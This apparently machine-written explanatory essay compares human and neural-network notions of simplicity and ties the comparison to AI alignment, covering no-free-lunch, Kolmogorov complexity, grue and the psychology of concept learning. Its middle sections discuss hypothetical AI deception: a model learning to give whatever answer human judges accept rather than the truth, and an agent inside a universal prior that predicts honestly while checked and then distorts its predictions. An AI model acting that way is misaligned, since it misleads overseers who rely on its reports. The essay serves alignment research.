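# Human and neural-network notions of simplicity: how they differ, why it matters for AI alignment, and whether they can be brought together

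## What makes one explanation simpler than another?

A notion of simplicity is a preference among explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner that goes beyond its examples has to favour some rules over others. People tend to favour the ones they find simple. Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, also lean towards simple rules, but their measure of simplicity is an unplanned result of how engineers build and train them, and it may rank the same rules differently. Such a difference matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on which rule it learned from its training examples.

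"Simple" has more than one meaning. Philosophers call a theory parsimonious if it postulates few kinds of entities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity traces attempts to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories, from early modern theology to present-day statistics. Machine learning researchers mostly measure simplicity by length, calling a rule simple if it has a short description. Anyone can measure that length, but the result depends on the language used to state the rule.

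### Many rules fit the same examples

An object with three yes/no features can be written as three digits, with 1 for a feature it has and 0 for a feature it lacks. Suppose the training data consist of 000, labeled 0, and 100, 010 and 001, each labeled 1. What label should 110 get?

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, including inputs not yet seen. With eight possible objects and two possible labels, there are 2^8 = 256 hypotheses. The four examples rule out all but 16. Two of those are easy to say in English: "at least one feature" and "an odd number of features".

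| Object | Label in the data | At least one feature | Odd number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | unknown | 1 | 1 |

In a world of eight objects, more examples would eventually settle which rule is correct. In real problems, many rules always fit the training set because it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible photographs or sentences.

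A learner that favours no rule over another cannot use its examples to predict the labels of unseen inputs. Suppose it gives the 16 surviving rules equal weight. Eight of them assign 110 the label 1 and eight assign it 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either label. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the same setting with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and which turn out tasty or not. After a taster has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl, four labelings of the other two remain. Any method's guesses about those two are both right under one labeling, half right under two, and both wrong under the fourth. Every method therefore has an average accuracy of one half across the four labelings, even one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

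Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, every learner performs at chance level on inputs it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the world. The error rate rises with the number of possible labels. In the version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), every learner averages nine errors in ten unseen inputs when there are ten possible labels.

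Wolpert took the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald convincingly object that giving every labeling equal weight is itself an assumption, one that amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add evidence that real-world data is easier to learn from than that assumption implies. They trained image-recognition networks on two standard picture collections and used the networks' predictions to compress the lists of labels. The compressed labels, the network and the decompression program together took far fewer bits than the plain lists, which would not have been possible if the labels had no pattern.

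Real data is compressible, so there is structure for a learner to find. But to draw conclusions from data, a learner also needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it pick one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Two learners with different inductive biases may still disagree about the next input. Bayesian statistics represents inductive bias as a prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. A simplicity measure is a rule that gives each hypothesis a complexity score, and a learner has a simplicity bias if it prefers hypotheses with low scores on some stated measure.

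The bias is hard to see in a neural network. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer produces the answer. The loss measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The computer calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process many times.

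A large network usually has many weight settings that bring the loss close to zero, and they can give different outputs on new inputs, just as the two rules do on 110. Engineers can add an explicit preference among these settings by putting a penalty into the loss, such as one on large weights. Without a penalty, training still ends at one of them. An implicit regulariser is a preference that comes from the architecture or training method rather than the loss.

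### Two languages, two simplest rules

Returning to 110, suppose the learner prefers the rule with the shorter formula. Call the three features a, b and c. To keep the counting easy, we define a formula's length as the total number of times these features occur in it.

The first language builds formulas by joining ANDs with ORs, and it allows "not" in front of a feature. "At least one feature" is then

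a OR b OR c,

which has length 3. "An odd number of features" has no such shortcut. The formula has to list the four objects that qualify:

(a AND not-b AND not-c) OR (not-a AND b AND not-c) OR (not-a AND not-b AND c) OR (a AND b AND c).

That has length 12.

The second language joins ANDs with exclusive-ORs and has no "not". A chain of exclusive-ORs is true when an odd number of its parts are true, so "an odd number of features" is simply

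a XOR b XOR c,

with length 3. Now "at least one feature" is the clumsy one:

a XOR b XOR c XOR (a AND b) XOR (a AND c) XOR (b AND c) XOR (a AND b AND c).

Its length is 12. (On 110 the parts a, b and "a AND b" are true. Three is odd, so the formula gives 1, as it should.)

A standard way to turn lengths into a prior is to give each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the minus length. In the first language, "at least one" gets 2^-3 and "odd number" gets 2^-12, so the prior favors "at least one" by 2^9, or 512 to 1. In the second language, the prior favors "odd number" by the same ratio. Both rules fit the four examples perfectly, so the examples don't change either ratio. Choosing between these two rules, a learner using the first language predicts 1 for 110 and a learner using the second predicts 0, with equal confidence, even though both saw the same data and followed Occam's razor.

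A third language could do without formulas and spell out every rule as a table of eight labels. All 256 rules would then have length 8 and equal weight, and the learner would be back in the world of the no-free-lunch theorem. Nor do the languages have to look very different for the verdict to change. Add "not" and the constant "true" to the second language, and "at least one feature" becomes

true XOR (not-a AND not-b AND not-c),

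with three feature occurrences. The 512-to-1 preference disappears.

### The shortest program

The arbitrariness seen in toy languages might disappear in a general-purpose programming language, which can express every rule that a computer can follow. Kolmogorov complexity therefore measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose language, that produces it. For a set of labels, the relevant measure is the length of the shortest program that takes the inputs and returns the labels.

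Kolmogorov complexity captures much of what people mean by a pattern. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, while a typical list of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than the list itself. As Goldblum and colleagues note, the share of strings that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1-k), so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is more an ideal than a practical tool. Researchers dispute whether neural networks come close to it.

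The hope about languages rests on the invariance theorem. Call a language universal if one can write in it an interpreter for any other programming language. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as its example. Putting a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of the shortest Lisp program for x gives a Python program for x, so the Python complexity of x exceeds its Lisp complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. Neither interpreter's length depends on x, so the gap between the two complexities stays within a fixed bound for every x.

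Andrey Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician for whom the measure is named, expected the constant to be hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, not tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his illustration that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is then almost uniquely defined. That is reasonable for a long novel, but a prior of 2^(−length) turns a difference of 100 bits into a factor of 2^100, which a small amount of data cannot offset. In the three-feature example, the two formula languages differ by 9 bits, while the whole table of labels holds only 8.

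*LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, because for any sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) also warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the theorem is true but offers little reassurance, because the order of the choices matters. If two languages are fixed first, the complexities per symbol they assign to a sequence converge as the sequence gets longer. But a learner with a finite data set starts with a fixed sequence, and the difference between its complexities in two languages can then be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are chosen. Even agreement about complexity per symbol does not ensure that two learners will converge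 on the same predictions.

Defenders of the programme answer that some languages are more natural than others. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), suggest that the assembly language of a simple processor is fairly unbiased. It may well be, in that nobody designed it to favour emerald theories or parity rules. Sterkenburg replies that arguing for a most natural machine looks very much like arguing for a particular inductive bias, and that seems right. The theorem gives no reason to pick one machine over another.

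### Paying for errors and for flexibility

Few useful rules fit every example, so a workable measure must weigh a shorter rule against a better fit. Description length does this by adding the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis to the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. The second number is small when the hypothesis made the data probable, because an outcome it gave probability p takes −log2 p bits to state. Goldblum and colleagues use this sum, plus a small extra term, as an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of a data set's labels.

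For example, a plain list of 1,000 yes/no labels takes 1,000 bits. Given a rough rule that is right 90% of the time and assigns its answers 90% probability, the labels take only about 469 bits. Given a finer rule that is right 99% of the time and equally well calibrated, they take about 81. The finer rule therefore gives a shorter total description if stating it takes fewer than 388 bits more than stating the rough one. With only 100 labels, that limit falls to about 39 bits, and the rough rule may give the shorter description.

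The choice of language mainly affects the length of the stated hypothesis, which stays fixed as data accumulate. The prior's influence can therefore fade, or "wash out" as people often say, but only if the new data distinguish between the hypotheses. In the previous example, both rules correctly predict the labels of 100 and 010, so a million more examples of those inputs would leave the two learners favouring opposite rules at 512 to 1. A single example of 110 would settle the disagreement, because the rules predict different labels for it.

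A related trade-off appears in Bayesian statistics, even without a built-in preference for short formulas. Suppose a model is a family of hypotheses, with prior probability spread over them. Under Bayes' rule, the family's score is the average probability that its hypotheses gave to the data, weighted by the prior. A flexible family includes hypotheses that fit almost any outcome, so only a small share of its probability goes to the outcome that occurs.

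The three features also illustrate this. A narrow family contains the eight rules of the form "at least one feature from this subset" (the empty subset gives the rule that always answers 0). A flexible family contains all 256 rules. If the rules within each family have equal weight, one in eight of the narrow family's rules fits the four examples, compared with 16 in 256, or one in sixteen, of the flexible family's. The examples therefore favor the narrow family by 2 to 1. If the other four objects all turn out to be labeled 1, the ratio grows to 32 to 1, because only one of the flexible family's 256 rules still fits. If 110 turns out to be labeled 0, no rule in the narrow family fits, but some in the flexible family still do. Bayesian comparison thus penalizes the flexible family for spreading its weight over more rules, but favors it when the narrow family cannot fit the data.

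This penalty does not settle the original disagreement, though. The family "an odd number of features from this subset" also has eight members, exactly one of which fits the four examples, so it also scores one in eight. The penalty depends on how widely a family spreads its probability over possible outcomes, and these two families spread it equally widely.

There is also a more general reason why Bayesian reasoning cannot make simplicity independent of language. Sterkenburg points out that code lengths and probabilities are two notations for the same thing, since a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^-L. Any computable way of making predictions therefore amounts to a simplicity bias under some code. We learn very little from the claim that a learner prefers simple hypotheses unless we know which measure of simplicity is meant.

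### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that inspecting a language is not enough to tell whether it is contrived, so we cannot rule out bad vocabularies this way before the counting starts.

Goodman's example concerns emeralds. Let t be some future time, and call a thing grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they make incompatible predictions about any emerald first examined after t.

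The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't object to grue just because its definition mentions a date and green needs none. Which definition needs the date depends on which words are basic. Let bleen mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker whose basic words were grue and bleen would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which mentions the date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, much like the two formula languages, each of which needs 12 symbols to express what the other expresses in 3.

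Goodman's own solution relies on past usage. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is, in his term, better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same track record, the one with the better entrenched words is preferred. This is a plausible description of what people do, but it doesn't prove that their habit leads to true predictions, and it makes the choice of vocabulary depend on the history of a particular community of speakers. A neural network gets its preferences from its architecture and training, and the distinctions it learns most easily need not be the ones for which English has a short word.

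## Why might the mismatch be a safety problem?

Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs happens to stand on snow. Two rules then fit the photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half has a lot of white pixels. The rules give different answers for a husky on grass, much as "at least one feature" and "an odd number of features" give different answers for 110.

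The example comes from Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. People find the white-pixel rule absurd because they already believe that breed names refer to dogs and not to backgrounds. A network starts without that belief, and Barnes thinks its architecture probably doesn't favor the interpretation that "husky" means a wolf-like dog. Counting white pixels may even be easier for a system that takes in raw pixels. Barnes trained no network on huskies, so this thought experiment illustrates how the two priors could differ but doesn't prove that they do.

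More photographs from the same source would not help. Engineers usually test a network on labelled examples held back from training, but the huskies in those pictures would stand on snow too, so the white-pixel rule would pass. The rule fails only out of distribution, on inputs from a different source than the training examples. With dogs the failure is easy to fix, because somebody can look at the picture of the husky on grass, see the mistake and add the picture to the training set. Barnes concedes that people have already solved the problem of telling breeds apart. The safety argument is about questions where nobody can tell by looking at an answer that it is wrong.

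### From a bad prior to a safety problem

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked with Barnes at OpenAI, set out the argument in 2020. It begins with the training method's prior, which may favour small weights, settings that gradient descent reaches easily, or settings that keep working when some of the network's units are switched off at random, depending on the method. Nobody chose these preferences to reflect their beliefs about the world, and Christiano thinks none comes close to what a person would ideally believe after seeing the same data.

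A network with a bad prior needs more data. Suppose a network's prior favours the white-pixel rule over the wolf-like rule by a million to one, and each photograph of a husky off the snow is nine times as probable under the wolf-like rule. The network would need seven such photographs to favour the wolf-like rule, whereas a person needs none. If the data never includes any, the network will keep favouring a rule that people reject.

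Christiano himself raises an obvious objection to the idea that this nuisance is dangerous. If neural networks are what works, everyone will use them, so systems that serve people and systems with other aims will learn from the same poor prior. He thinks of alignment partly as a competition, in which people stay safe if AI working on their behalf can do as well as AI working towards anything else. A handicap that both sides share equally would not matter in that competition.

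Christiano doubts that the mismatch hinders all aims equally. It does the most harm on questions that people cannot check, and some aims never depend on such questions. An AI system that helps people flourish in the long run has to judge whether a plan leaves them in a good position, which nobody can measure directly, whereas a system that accumulates paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, can count them. Christiano compares people who rely only on checkable answers to a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something and keeping the one with the better measured result. Such a company would use up everything it failed to measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

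For this to end badly, people must care about facts they cannot check, those facts must give an advantage to whoever can use them, and some AI system must be able to use them in pursuit of a long-term goal that conflicts with human flourishing. The first condition is hard to deny. The second is plausible, though it rests mostly on the company analogy. The least certain premise is that developers will build systems with such long-term goals, or train them by accident. The argument gains some support from the fact that people need training to reach one particular goal, their own flourishing, whereas the danger arises if training can reach even one goal that benefits from gathering influence.

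### Predictors inside the prior

Christiano also has a stranger answer to the point about a shared handicap. It concerns what a learner may find when it searches a very wide class of hypotheses, and it is easiest to follow for Solomonoff induction. This idealised method applies the 2^(−length) prior to every possible program and predicts with the programs that have matched the data so far. Its prior P is universal, which means that for any other computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every sequence x,

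P(x) ≥ c · Q(x).

P therefore does worse than Q by at most log2(1/c) bits in total. Like the constant in the invariance theorem, this fixed loss can matter a lot when data are limited.

Christiano argues that the program with the most weight may then describe an agent that reasons about the world, rather than the world itself. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the idea with a deliberately bad programming language called python^10. It works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, and quoted text in python^10 needs no repetition. The shortest version of nearly any program is therefore exec, with each letter typed ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, these shortest programs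 would all bypass them.

An intelligent agent could serve the same purpose as Python here. Drawing a program at random is a crude way to form beliefs, and an agent could improve on it before seeing any data. Since the agent exists, it can ignore worlds without observers, and it can work out which kinds of description make sense. If its better prior saves more bits than it takes to describe the agent, the shortest good predictor will include the agent and use its beliefs to make predictions.

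Xu suggests that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a simple universe in which agents evolve, compared with at least a million bytes for the information that comes with any important decision. He bases the first figure on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off under a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in as little as six bytes, and he allows extra for a starting pattern and a way to read off the output. Both figures are guesses, and the size of a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life is especially uncertain.

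Such an agent predicts well because good predictions serve some aim of its own, and many different aims could lead it to do this. It might predict accurately as long as somebody checks, then distort its predictions when that serves its aim. Xu argues that a program containing such an agent need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly on account of this strategy, because the agent can work out the strategy for itself. The worry resembles the claim that scheming AI systems are simple, though here the schemer is inside a hypothesis about the world.

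Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) argues that agents inside a program cannot find out how the program turns events in their world into output, so they cannot steer it, however clever they are. Christiano replied in the discussion below it that they could act on many possible output channels at once. He added that a program that reads out one particular camera on Earth also needs a contrived rule for finding it, and that a signal a whole civilisation had made conspicuous might be easier to find. This seems a fair answer to the objection that such a program would be contrived, but it relies on a civilisation putting enormous effort into a project that gives it no feedback.

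In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) writes that he now takes the argument more seriously but still has many reservations. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not have a built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. No such computer can run it, so any real system would use an approximation. A commenter on the post notes that one can limit the programs' length and running time and keep a similar guarantee. The total excess error, compared with any efficient predictor within those limits, is at most the number of bits in that predictor's shortest program.

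That guarantee is weak if an honest predictor takes many bits to write down. If it takes a million, the bound permits a million bits of excess error, and a prediction that gives the true outcome one chance in a thousand adds only about ten bits. An agent could therefore stay far inside the bound and still mislead people on the few occasions that mattered.

The larger difficulty is that neural networks are very different from Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so it doesn't penalize a program for the computation needed to simulate a whole universe, whereas a network has a limited number of operations for each input. Sterkenburg observes that researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning, but a network would have to resemble it very closely to inherit its most exotic hypotheses. Christiano himself considered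 it unclear how serious the problem is in practice. A more down-to-earth version of the worry requires only that a network contain a model of the person asking it questions, which it could easily do.

### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano calls information inaccessible if people can neither check it nor expect a model to report it correctly as a by-product of training on things they can check. If a model trained to forecast tomorrow could also forecast next month, next month's events would count as accessible. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) lists some of Christiano's contrasts. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. They can check what is on a financial statement more easily than how much money they really have.

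A network may contain the inaccessible information in such a pair because it helps predict the accessible information, but the inaccessible information is difficult to extract. In this debate, a model "knows" something if it uses the information to do its task.

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, starts with the most obvious method, which is to train a system on some task, such as making money, while also training it to answer questions that people can answer reliably. If the system then buys a stock because it predicts a merger, we would like it to mention the merger when asked about the purchase. It would do so under the intended policy of answering each question truthfully, as far as it knows. But it might instead learn the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer a human judge would give or accept. The two policies agree on the training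 questions, where people know the answers, but can differ on a merger that nobody has foreseen.

Both policies need a model of the world, which may account for nearly all of their complexity. The intended policy must also translate the network's internal representation into human language. The instrumental policy must predict what people would say, which a network that deals with people may already be able to do. *Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021) describes the instrumental policy as short because it only has to use existing machinery to find the most convincing explanation.

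Christiano illustrates the point with made-up numbers. In his example, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, the translator takes 10,000, and the instruction to look up the human answer takes 1,000. The two complete systems differ in length by less than one part in a hundred million, yet a prior of 2^(−length) favours the instrumental policy by 2^9,000 to 1.

Mistakes in the training data also favour the instrumental policy, and they could outweigh even a prior that favoured honesty. Suppose people answer 1% of yes/no questions wrongly and the network can predict which ones. For every 1,000 labels, the honest policy needs about 81 extra bits to account for the errors, while the instrumental policy reproduces them with no extra bits. Even if the prior favoured the honest policy by 9,000 bits, the instrumental policy would catch up after about 111,000 labels.

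Only errors that the network can recognise have this effect. If a person overlooks a chair hidden behind a table, and the network has not detected the chair either, the wrong label gives neither policy an advantage. A judge can also make the opposite error and reject a true explanation because it sounds false. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he refuses it every third day. A judge may well prefer the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream when it is cold, and that today is cold. Training on that judge's approval would reward the false explanation.

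### Is honesty the simpler rule?

Many machine learning researchers expect training to favor the honest policy. "Answer as well as you can" looks like a very simple rule, and it covers every question without requiring the model to work out what someone else thinks. Christiano reports, based on seven years of conversations, that a large fraction of people who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly.

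The disagreement is partly about language again. "Tell the truth" is shorter in English than "work out what the judge would say, then say that", but a policy's simplicity for a network depends on how much machinery it adds to what the network already has. For honesty, this depends on how closely the network's internal concepts match human ones. If something inside the network already corresponds to a merger, reporting the merger should take little extra machinery. If its forecasts rely on patterns that no person has a name for, translating them into human terms could take a lot. Language models are a harder case because their training text contains a great deal of both sincere explanation and material for learning to predict people, and it is not obvious which policy that favours.

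Flint argues that people cannot identify honest models by judging their outputs. He imagines a world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newtonian mechanics. Its researchers train a network that predicts the planets' positions very accurately. They also want it to explain the planets' motion, so they reward it for accurate predictions and for short, plausible explanations. They can't reward it for the true explanation because they don't know what that is, and they end up training it to produce explanations that people find plausible. Flint concludes that engineers have to understand how a model works inside. He would like more AI to be designed, as aeroplanes are, and less to be found by search. Christiano replied that, for now, search works much better than design in AI.

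Flint assumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are surely the most compact way to predict the planets. A reader objected that astronomers made good predictions long before Newton. The objection is strong because Flint's argument depends on the network having learned the theory that people find simplest. If the network had learned something more like a system of circles upon circles, it would contain no law of gravity to extract.

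Optimists can accept most of what Flint says about evaluation, including that training scores cannot separate the honest policy from the merely convincing one, and still expect the network's inductive bias to favour the honest policy. Flint gives no reason to think that it will favour the other, but his argument does show how much optimists rely on a bias that nobody chose. Christiano would rather have human judgement guide generalisation to new kinds of question than rely on that bias.

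### What would test the premises

Researchers can easily test whether a network prefers a rule based on white pixels to one based on wolf-like dogs. They can train networks on examples that both rules fit equally well, then show them inputs on which the rules disagree. Asking people about the same inputs would show whether their prior really differs from the networks'.

Testing honesty takes more care, because experimenters need questions that the network was never trained to answer but whose answers they can check. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes taking a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text and training it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The training includes correct answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but none about tone. The model must have learned something about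 tone, since tone helps to predict the next word, and the experiment tests whether the model reports what it has learned. Bilingual speakers can check the answers. Since tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano suggests comparing models on the same kind of question, some trained with correct answers to it and some without.

He suspected that this version would fail and suggested also rewarding answers about tone just for sounding sensible. Someone who knows no French can tell that "en colère means angry" does not answer a question about whether the author is sad. After this extra training, the model should either tell the truth about tone or bluff well. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* warned that the training could hide the problem instead of fixing it, by making answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. Marking the answers for accuracy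 would expose this in the experiment, but nobody can mark them in real use.

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He thought success should make pessimists less gloomy, while a model that learned to bluff would seriously challenge the most optimistic views. But success with French would provide little evidence about superhuman knowledge, because the training text already contains many honest explanations of French sentences. A cleaner test would use a system that plays a game such as StarCraft but was not trained on any text about it.

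More recent work bears on the question less directly. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested remedies on models that generate statements they believe to be false. Of these, training on general anti-deception data and prompting for honesty worked best. The benefit from general data is encouraging because it suggests that honesty carries over from one setting to another. But experimenters can score such remedies only where they can tell which statements are false, so the result does not cover the questions that worry Christiano most.

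*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* finds that models that behave in dishonest-looking ways do not seem to become dishonest in general. This makes hidden agents with their own aims somewhat less worrying. The finding is less relevant to the instrumental policy, which a model can follow without any urge to deceive if it habitually gives the answer a person would accept.

The claim that agents dominate a universal prior is the hardest to test, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Experiments on networks could at most show whether training for prediction alone produces systems that pursue goals. None of these tests would establish that knowledge that people can't check gives unaligned systems a decisive advantage, because that depends on how people deploy AI and what they let it control.

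## What do people treat as simple?

The safety argument compares two priors, and psychologists have studied the human one since the 1960s. They can't observe it directly, so they measure how hard people find a category to learn, which of two explanations people choose, or what mistakes people make while learning a rule. Then they look for a simplicity measure that predicts the results.

### Short formulas and easy categories

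In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to learn categories containing four of the eight objects that three yes/no features allow. There are 70 such categories but only six logical types, if categories that differ only by swapping features or reversing a feature's values count as the same type. People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

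Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained this order by the length of the shortest formula for each type. His formulas used AND, OR and NOT, and he measured their length by counting every occurrence of a feature, as in the three-feature example. He also let formulas nest, which shortens the formula for the odd-or-even rule from 12 feature occurrences to 10.

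| Type | Objects in the category | Feldman's length | Length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 |
| III | if c is present, those without b; if not, those without a | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | 6 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of features is present | 10 | 10 |

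Feldman's lengths match the human order exactly, but two of them are too long. No fast method is known for finding the shortest formula in general, so he used approximate ones. For type III he lists a formula of length 6, although

(not-b AND c) OR (not-a AND not-c)

picks out the same four objects with length 4. Type IV has a formula of length 5. With these corrections types II and III tie, although people find type II easier. The measure still gets both ends of the scale right.

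The order of difficulty for people is also evidence against some languages. If exclusive-or were a basic operation, type VI would have length 3, which would tie it with type V and make it simpler than types III and IV. People find it harder than all three. This gives a reason, which logic alone does not, to prefer a language without exclusive-or as a basic operation.

Feldman then tested all 41 logical types with three or four features and two to four members. His 215 participants learned "species" of amoeba that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. A screen showed every member in its upper half and every non-member in its lower half for 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the category. Participants then sorted all the amoebas from memory. They were less accurate when the shortest formula was longer, and more accurate when the smaller group, rather than the larger one,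 was labelled "examples". Together, formula length and labelling explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest may come from lengths that Feldman overestimated, but he suspected that people also used strategies he had not identified.

The labelling effect cannot come from formula length, because a category and its complement always have equally short formulas. The effect helps explain an old finding that people learn "a AND b" more easily than "a OR b". With two yes-or-no features, each rule separates one object from the other three, but only AND makes that object the positive example.

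A category's complexity depends on which logical operators are used to describe it, in this case AND, OR and NOT, so Feldman went too far in concluding that difficulty reflects intrinsic mathematical complexity rather than "some idiosyncratic and uniquely human bias". His experiment also didn't test how people generalise, because they had already seen every object with its label. It measured how well they could compress and remember a category, and people may not choose a rule they find easy to remember when other rules also fit.

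In *The logic of human learning* (2000), the psychologist Nick Chater called the experiment an important result in a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman widened the domain somewhat in *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), where they found that description length also accounted well for how people learn two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones.

### The mind as a compressor

A much broader claim is that people look for short descriptions in everything they perceive, learn and think about. In *Simplicity*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) trace this idea to the physicist Ernst Mach and restate it using Kolmogorov complexity. In their version, the mind should prefer, among the patterns that fit the data, the one that gives the data the shortest code.

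Some of the best examples of people preferring the shorter description come from vision. A straight line in an image could be the projection of an irregular curve that looks straight from one angle, but people see a straight line, which takes fewer bits to describe. Similarly, a small ellipse in an image could be a small ellipse facing the viewer or a large one tilted steeply away. Both fit the image, but people see the one facing them because the tilted one takes longer to describe. A slight change in a steep tilt alters the image a great deal, so the description needs extra digits to give the angle precisely enough.

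Chater and Vitányi acknowledge two obstacles to testing the proposal. The length of a description depends on how the mind represents its input, which psychologists dispute. And people may prefer the simplest pattern they can find but fail to find the simplest one there is. These obstacles make the proposal hard to refute, because an unknown representation or a failed search could always explain a result that seems to contradict it. The evidence from the brain is mixed. Early vision seems to compress its input, but Chater and Vitányi note that the brain also uses highly redundant codes.

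*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) questions many researchers' argument that simplicity should guide mental representations because they are a sort of theory and simplicity is a good standard for theories. Endress argues from the history of science that theories have other standards besides formal simplicity and fit to the evidence. If so, the analogy with theories gives no reason to expect a single standard in the mind.

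### Measuring the human description language

Researchers can make the representation problem easier by treating the human description language as an unknown and estimating it. They start from the idea of a "language of thought", in which people build complex concepts by combining basic ones, called primitives. On this view, a concept is a small program that takes an object and returns yes or no, and learning the concept means finding a program that reproduces the labels.

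Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built a model of this kind for categories like Feldman's. (This is the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher of grue.) It combines a prior favouring short rules with evidence from labelled examples. The model reproduced classic results on which categories are hard to learn and matched the graded way people extend a category to new objects. But its designers chose the language for the rules, writing each one as ANDs joined by ORs.

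Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, instead compared many languages by how well each predicted people's mistakes. They told 1,596 people online that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language. Participants saw a set of one to five shapes, guessed which were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen as they moved to the next set. There were 25 sets for each concept, and the 108 concepts ranged from "circle" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object". Unlike Feldman's participants, they had to generalise at every step.

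Each candidate language was a grammar with a probability for every choice it allows, such as expanding a rule with AND. The prior probability of a complete rule h is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it, so its length in bits is

L(h) = −log2 p1 − log2 p2 − … − log2 pn.

If the grammar chose AND with probability 1/4 and exclusive-or with probability 1/64, for example, AND would take 2 bits to specify and exclusive-or would take 6. A language can therefore include both primitives but need more bits for one than the other, and the experimenters can estimate how many bits each one takes.

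They can do so because languages with the same expressive power predict different mistakes. One operation, NAND ("not both"), is enough to express every rule that AND, OR and NOT can express, but "A or B" becomes

(A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B).

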